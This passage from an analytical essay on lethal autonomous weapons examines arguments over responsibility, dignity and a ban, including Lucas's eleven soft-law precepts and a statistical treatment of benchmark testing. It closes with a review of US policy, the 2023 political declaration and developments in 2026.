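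Sparrow grants that accidents happen in war. He objects to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to find anyone responsible, so the strength of his objection depends partly on how common blameless errors would be. The ethicist Wendell Wallach, who supports a ban, expects such errors to recur. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Communications of the ACM, 2017), he draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which happen in very complex systems even when nobody does anything wrong. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is the standard example. But the better an army knows that its weapon will fail unpredictably, the harder it is to call the resulting deaths blameless. Launching the weapon near civilians would be reckless, and Lucas's reply would apply again.

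The more serious gap concerns carelessness. A commander who never asks how a drone performs in rain, and who has received no alarming reports, may well escape liability under the doctrine of command responsibility, which does not punish a mere failure to find out. Human Rights Watch also asks whether one drone's mistake would put commanders on notice about every drone of the same model. The law is unclear on this, although identical software is likely to repeat the mistake. Lucas is too confident that existing law covers careless commanders. States could close much of the gap by making careless deployment a crime and requiring armies to share reports of failures, so the gap does not by itself justify a ban.

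In his 2023 book, Lucas adds that engineers and military officers have professional duties to avoid recklessness and criminal negligence. These duties help with careless people if their professions enforce them, but they don't give the farmer's family anyone to blame.

### Wallach's proposal to call the weapons evil in themselves

Wallach had made a different proposal in January 2013 in *Terminating the Terminator* (Wallach, 2013). He argued that machines that pick targets and start using force against them are *mala in se* (evil in themselves, whatever their purpose or result). His other examples were rape and biological weapons. He wrote that machines lack discrimination, empathy and the ability to weigh civilian deaths against military aims. He added that delegating life-and-death decisions to them is immoral because they "cannot be held responsible for their actions".

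Wallach wanted President Obama to declare by executive order that deliberate attacks by fully autonomous weapons already violated the law of war. He hoped that NATO and then other states would follow. He called his principle "something less than the absolute ban" that Human Rights Watch sought. ICRAC's *Moral Machines Guru takes moral high ground on autonomous weapons* publicised the proposal with approval.

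Lucas holds that a lawful mission does not become unlawful just because an army changes the technology it uses, but he makes an exception for means that are evil in themselves. Wallach puts autonomous weapons in that category, by analogy with rape and biological weapons. If Wallach is right, Lucas's argument fails for these weapons. Lucas answers in a footnote that the analogy is not obvious, and that Wallach relies on the "largely discredited objection that machines cannot be held accountable".

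The first objection is a good one, because engineers might correct poor discrimination and poor judgment, whereas no improvement could make rape acceptable. Wallach's later article weakens the analogy further by limiting the label to offensive uses and allowing exceptions for missile defence, possibly for weapons that attack only unmanned submarines, and probably for machines protecting refugees. The first two exceptions are easy to reconcile with his claim that killing by machine is evil in itself, since those weapons need not kill anyone. A machine that shoots people to protect refugees is much harder to reconcile with it.

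The second objection fails. Lucas says in the same essay that a machine could not "be held accountable for its actions", which is Wallach's premise. He rejects only the further inference that nobody is accountable. Even that inference had hardly been discredited by 2013, and he names nobody in his footnote who had refuted it.

### When the machine obeys the law perfectly

Peter Asaro of the Robot Arms Control Committee argues that people may not delegate the authority to kill to an automated process, however well engineered. As he understands the law, it requires someone to consider the lives at stake before taking them, as well as to distinguish lawful from unlawful targets. A commander can pass that duty to another responsible person and supervise them, but a machine cannot take it on. If a machine became better than soldiers at recognising civilians, Asaro would have it advise the soldiers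 and leave the decision to them. He also objects to having a tired operator approve targets from a list, because the person deciding needs time, training and enough information to judge.

Asaro compares this to a trial. A defendant has a right to have people consider the case, and a program would not satisfy that right even if it reached the correct verdict more often. But most victims of war get nothing like a trial. An artillery crew shelling a trench does not consider the men in it one by one. If Asaro requires a decision about each person, he rules out a lot of ordinary warfare. If a decision about a group is enough, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against a known tank column may have made one. His argument is strongest against a weapon that searches a wide area for hours, because the commander cannot know whom it will find.

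The objection based on human dignity also applies to a machine that obeys perfectly. Human Rights Watch argues in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that the objection would remain even if the weapons made no errors, because dignity concerns how someone decides to kill as well as who dies. A machine cannot understand what a life is worth, and its developers have reduced its future victims to data points long before it encounters them.

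*Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later argument of Sparrow's, denies that autonomous weapons show enemy combatants less respect than accepted weapons do. A cruise missile has no more regard for its victims than a robot does. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that a person chose the missile's target, but they then face Asaro's question of how specific that choice must be. They also have to say how many deaths they would accept for the sake of dignity. If autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians as weapons under human control, insisting on human decisions would double the number of civilians killed, and it is hard to see how that respects the additional victims.

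Lucas accepts much of Asaro's position. One of his precepts forbids leaving the decision to attack "solely to an unmanned system in the absence of human oversight", and he credits the idea to Asaro. Oversight may be less than Asaro wants, since a supervisor who can cancel an attack has not necessarily decided to make it. Lucas offers almost no answer to the dignity objection. He told the Santa Clara audience that if robots ever judged the moral and legal side of war better than people, it would seem right to use them, because they are never angry or racist. This argument appeals to results, but under the dignity objection, good results are not enough. In 2013 he dismissed such worries as "moral hand-wringing", but that became harder to do once he had agreed with Sparrow that a lawful act can still be wrong.

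## The rules Lucas proposed instead of a ban

Lucas wanted armies and engineers to follow "soft law", meaning agreed principles, codes and best practices that guide conduct without legal force. He took the idea from the 2011 article he wrote with Marchant and colleagues, which contrasts it with the "hard law" of treaties. Treaties take a lot of time and resources to negotiate and are difficult to enforce or amend. People who know a technology can write a code fairly quickly and revise it when the technology changes.

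The article's most successful example comes from genetics. In 1975, scientists who were worried about the safety of early genetic engineering met at Asilomar in California and drew up guidelines for their own experiments. A year later, the US National Institutes of Health turned these into rules for anyone who took its grants. Scientists around the world widely complied, probably in part because the rules were tied to funding.

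Marchant and colleagues admit that soft law is less binding than a treaty and often less specific. Anyone can write a code, and no code has more authority than another. In synthetic biology, for example, the US government and two other groups each proposed one. The Australia Group, in which 41 countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, depends entirely on its members' good faith. Marchant and colleagues conclude that a code "will not likely be sufficient" for lethal autonomous robots, though it could be the "starting point of an eventual treaty".

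Lucas left out that last point in 2013. He recommended soft law "rather than a rush toward proposing unenforceable treaties", as if governments had to choose between the two. The earlier article had surveyed the options without picking one. Among them was a framework convention, in which states first agree to little more than regular meetings and add binding protocols later, as they did to protect the ozone layer. A campaigner whose eventual goal was a ban could support the same approach.

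### The eleven precepts

The precepts cover unmanned systems in war and in domestic security work such as border control.

| No. | Lucas's name for it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mission legality | A lawful mission stays lawful when only the technology changes, unless the new weapon is already illegal or evil in itself |
| 2 | Unnecessary risk | Armies owe their own forces the least possible risk |
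| 3 | Moral asymmetry of adversaries | They owe the enemy no such protection, and no equality of weapons |
| 4 | Greatest proportional compliance | They must use the available means that best comply with the law and the rules of engagement |
| 5 | Modified Arkin test | A machine may replace people if it obeys the law at least as reliably, and must do so if it improves compliance and reduces risk to them |
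| 6 | Nondelegation | Nobody may leave a decision to attack solely to a machine without human oversight, and operators stay accountable |
| 7 | Due care | Developers must follow precepts 1–5 and test rigorously |
| 8 | Product liability | Victims receive compensation for errors that happen despite due care |
| 9 | Criminal negligence | Courts may punish developers who wilfully disregard the precepts or falsify tests |
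| 10 | Benchmarking | Testers measure human performance in advance, and the machine must match or beat it |
| 11 | Orientation | Everyone involved attends a seminar of at least eight hours and signs the precepts |

Lucas illustrates precept 1 with an aircraft whose pilot is replaced by "demonstrably reliable software". If a pilot could lawfully bomb a fuel depot, so could the software. This is partly right, but a change of technology can change the facts that made the mission lawful. A pilot who sees a school bus stop beside the depot can break off the attack. Using software that can't recognise the bus increases the expected harm to civilians. The precept also gives no reason to oppose a ban, because it exempts weapons that a treaty already prohibits.

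Precept 2 draws on the philosopher Bradley Strawser, who argued in 2010 that armies have a duty to use uncrewed aircraft when this protects their pilots. Lucas asks for "every possible minimization of risk" to an army's own people. Taken literally, that could favour machines that shoot early and endanger bystanders. Precept 4 presumably rules this out, but Lucas doesn't say which precept takes priority.

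In Precept 3, Lucas addresses the complaint that it is unfair to use drones against people who have none. He answers that war is not a jousting match, which seems sufficient. But he also describes the enemy as engaged in "presumably illegal and morally unjustifiable activities", with the Taliban and drug cartels as his examples. In a war between states, each army presumes this about the other, so the presumption is no use in a code meant for both.

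Precept 4 resembles the existing legal duty to choose the least harmful feasible means of attack, a duty Schmitt had stressed. Lucas also applies it to other technologies, so an army must use a cyberattack instead of a bombing raid if the cyberattack would achieve the same result with less destruction. The precept can also count against autonomous weapons, since an army would have to use remotely piloted drones instead if they complied better with the law.

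### The Arkin test with numbers

Lucas compares the Arkin test to the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if nobody can tell its behaviour from a person's. A weapon passes the Arkin test if it complies with the law at least as reliably as people do "under similar circumstances". He concedes that calling this a test of robot "morality" is somewhat misleading, because it measures only legal compliance.

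The test is useful because a weapon can fail it, but the result depends heavily on which soldiers the weapon is compared with. Exhausted conscripts are easier to outperform than a well-trained crew. If the benchmark counted the prisoners whom soldiers murder, a machine could kill some prisoners and still pass. Those murders are crimes, so the fair comparison is with soldiers who are trying to obey the law, but Lucas does not specify this.

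Precept 10 is meant to turn the test into a measurement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human crews misidentify 2% of targets in some task, and that a machine then identifies *n* targets without a mistake. If its true error rate were 2%, the chance of such a clean run would be 0.98ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, testers need that chance to be under 5%:

0.98ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

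The machine therefore needs 149 error-free trials, or 236 trials if testers allow one mistake. A test this small can also reject a good machine. One with a true error rate of 1%, half that of the crews, would make at least one mistake in 149 trials about 78% of the time. Showing that a machine beats crews who err once in 10,000 cases would take about 30,000 error-free trials.

Success in a clear desert does not show how the machine will perform in a rainy town, so each set of conditions needs its own trials, preferably with someone trying to fool the machine. The calculation also assumes that testers know the human error rate exactly. If crews made two mistakes in 100 attempts, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

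A harder problem is that benchmarks require testers to know the correct answers. Testers can check whether a vehicle is a tank, but they have no agreed set of correct answers about whether civilian deaths were excessive. Benchmarks therefore suit distinction much better than proportionality.

### Penalties for developers

Under Precepts 7 to 9, developers' work counts as lawful and moral if they follow the precepts in good faith and test rigorously. Product liability law then deals with any remaining errors. Developers who skip or falsify tests may face trial, even at the International Criminal Court, and Lucas accepts the death penalty where domestic law provides for it.

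Precept 9 lists research, design and manufacturing but not use, so it does not cover a careless commander. Precept 11 does cover users, though oddly, since it appears to make people who skip the seminar criminally liable for any later accident in their work.

The drafting also leaves unclear whether a developer's duty of care includes providing for human oversight. Precept 7, which defines due care, requires developers to comply rigorously with precepts 1 to 5 but omits precept 6, the nondelegation rule. Precept 8 then refers to due care "as defined in Precept 6", although the definition is in precept 7. Both errors would make sense if Lucas had inserted the nondelegation rule into a finished list.

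### A machine that must be used but may not decide

If an anti-tank drone hit fewer wrong targets than human crews and kept those crews out of danger, precept 5 would oblige the army to use it. Precept 6 would still forbid letting the drone decide to attack on its own. The army could usually obey both by having someone watch the drone and cancel bad attacks.

Precepts 5 and 6 conflict when oversight makes the results worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the drone misidentifies 1% of targets by itself, but 3% when stressed supervisors can overrule it. Precept 5 then favours removing the supervisors, but precept 6 forbids it. Lucas doesn't say which precept takes priority. He could apply the Arkin test to the drone and its supervisors together, but then the army would have to accept the extra errors. Or he could count the commander's decision to launch as oversight, but then precept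 6 would forbid almost nothing.

The first reading fits the text better, because Lucas calls precept 6 a prohibition on delegating authority to unmanned systems. On that reading, he is closer to the campaigners than his attack on a ban suggests, though their standard of "meaningful human control" is still stricter. An operator who watches thirty drones and has ten seconds to veto each attack provides human oversight, but not the considered decision that Asaro wants. The draft treaty text in Geneva would also limit targets, area and duration, which precept 6 does not.

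"Meaningful" is also vague, and how much control is enough depends on its purpose. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic discusses this question in a collection of papers that Lucas co-edited, which *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Helkala, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) introduces. Something like the Arkin test can show whether a supervisor helps reduce civilian deaths, but no error rate can show whether the supervisor's control is enough to respect the dignity of the people killed.

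### Soft law, consensus and compliance

Lucas calls his list soft law, but it includes war-crimes trials and compulsory seminars, which are not voluntary. The International Criminal Court can try only the crimes in its founding treaty, so states would have to amend that treaty to make falsifying tests a war crime in itself. Lucas hoped to avoid that kind of negotiation. The United States, Russia and China have also not joined the court.

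Lucas also presents the precepts as an "emerging consensus" without showing that one exists, though he sensibly asks readers to discuss the extent to which the precepts "are in fact widely held". Most campaigners would agree that weapons need testing and that people must stay accountable. But they reject the duty to use machines in precept 5 and the assurance in precept 7 that careful development of such weapons is moral.

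Lawless governments can ignore precepts as easily as a ban. Lucas's best answer is precept 11, which requires procurement officials to write the human benchmarks into contracts. A government can then refuse to buy a weapon that fails to meet them, without needing any other country's consent, much as the grant rules worked after Asilomar. This restrains a careful government's suppliers but not its enemies, so a government afraid of being the only one to hold back still has no promise that they will do the same.

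### American policy and the 2023 declaration

The Pentagon issued its own rules, Directive 3000.09, on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*. The directive is meant to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks, according to a notice by the Federation of American Scientists. The directive also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

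According to Green's summary of his 2013 talk at Santa Clara, Lucas said that Pentagon guidelines let robots be autonomous or lethal but not both. The Pentagon's directive actually allowed lethal autonomous weapons if senior officials approved them before development and again before fielding. Some weapons could skip that review, including certain defences against incoming missiles and autonomous systems that used non-lethal force against equipment. Lucas may have had the exemption for non-lethal systems in mind, or Green may have compressed a more careful remark.

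The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but left its core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Like Lucas's precepts, it relies on testing and human responsibility. It also lets named officials refuse a weapon, which Lucas's list does not. But it does not require weapons to match human performance, and it provides no compensation for victims. Outsiders struggle to see how it works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions to the Pentagon about the reviews.

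In *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The revision was still pending in late July. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. Marchant and colleagues counted easy revision among the advantages of soft law, but a government can loosen a policy as easily as it can tighten one. Senator Gallego (2026) raised this worry a week after the order, asking the Pentagon how it would reduce the risks if a faster process cut testing or human judgment.

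The memorandum also uses contracts in nearly the opposite way to precept 11. Lucas wanted contracts to hold weapons to a standard of lawful conduct. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum requires contracts that stop vendors from disabling critical systems without federal approval, and it orders the termination of contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that accountability stays within the military chain of command, without outside regulators.

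Some senators wanted firmer rules. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would write the requirement for human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would require:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or stop the system
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
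- realistic tests against opponents who adapt
- a repository of failures and near misses

These provisions are more specific than precept 6 and would have the force of law. But the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Pentagon had proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds.

The closest international equivalent of Lucas's precepts is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. More than fifty states have endorsed it. They make a political but not legally binding commitment to legal reviews, senior oversight of the riskiest uses, training, and testing throughout a system's life. They also agree to keep the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration does not set a human benchmark, provide for compensation,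 or ban leaving lethal decisions to machines.

The declaration supports Lucas's view that states can agree on soft law faster than on a treaty. But Russia and China have not endorsed it, so soft law has not solved the problem of states not taking part, which Lucas raised as an objection to a ban.

### Lucas's later work

Lucas continued to prefer soft law. The abstract of a talk he gave in 2019, on the University of Bath's *Ethics for Military Engineering* (2019) page, describes codes of conduct as "a far better prospect for success" than further efforts to reform international law. It notes that years of diplomacy had produced no substantive agreement.

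Lucas had become more cautious about what the machines could do. In their 2016 article, Sparrow and Lucas expected distinction to be easier at sea than elsewhere but identified four cases in which it remained a "profound challenge". They thought proportionality looked very difficult for machines even at sea, if one counts environmental damage and enemy deaths. They also discussed what standard of compliance autonomous weapons should meet, a question Lucas had answered in one sentence in precept 5.

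The 2023 book includes a chapter titled "Laws for LAWS" (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems) and another on law and ethics for defence industries and engineers. The publisher says the book examines how the engineering and military professions might improve their "voluntary constraints" on misconduct. It also considers existing law, so the emphasis on professional duty does not mean that Lucas had abandoned legal penalties.

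The 2023 editorial focuses on the people who serve alongside AI systems and treats "clear lines of human responsibility" as paramount. It also describes the effect of AI on ideas of human dignity as "particularly problematic". Ten years earlier, Lucas had wanted to replace moral debate with engineering standards.

Cole, Howard and colleagues (2024) give the most direct answer to why a state would follow voluntary rules. In *Artificial Intelligence in Military Planning and Operations*, which Lucas co-wrote, they contend that using AI ethically brings military advantages through alliances, sustainable use and better dealings with private companies. A government that values its allies has some reason to agree, but it may still prefer a supplier that sets no limits. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic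 mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions". A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, and Vincent (2026) reports in DefenseScoop that 17 former officials warned the court that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".
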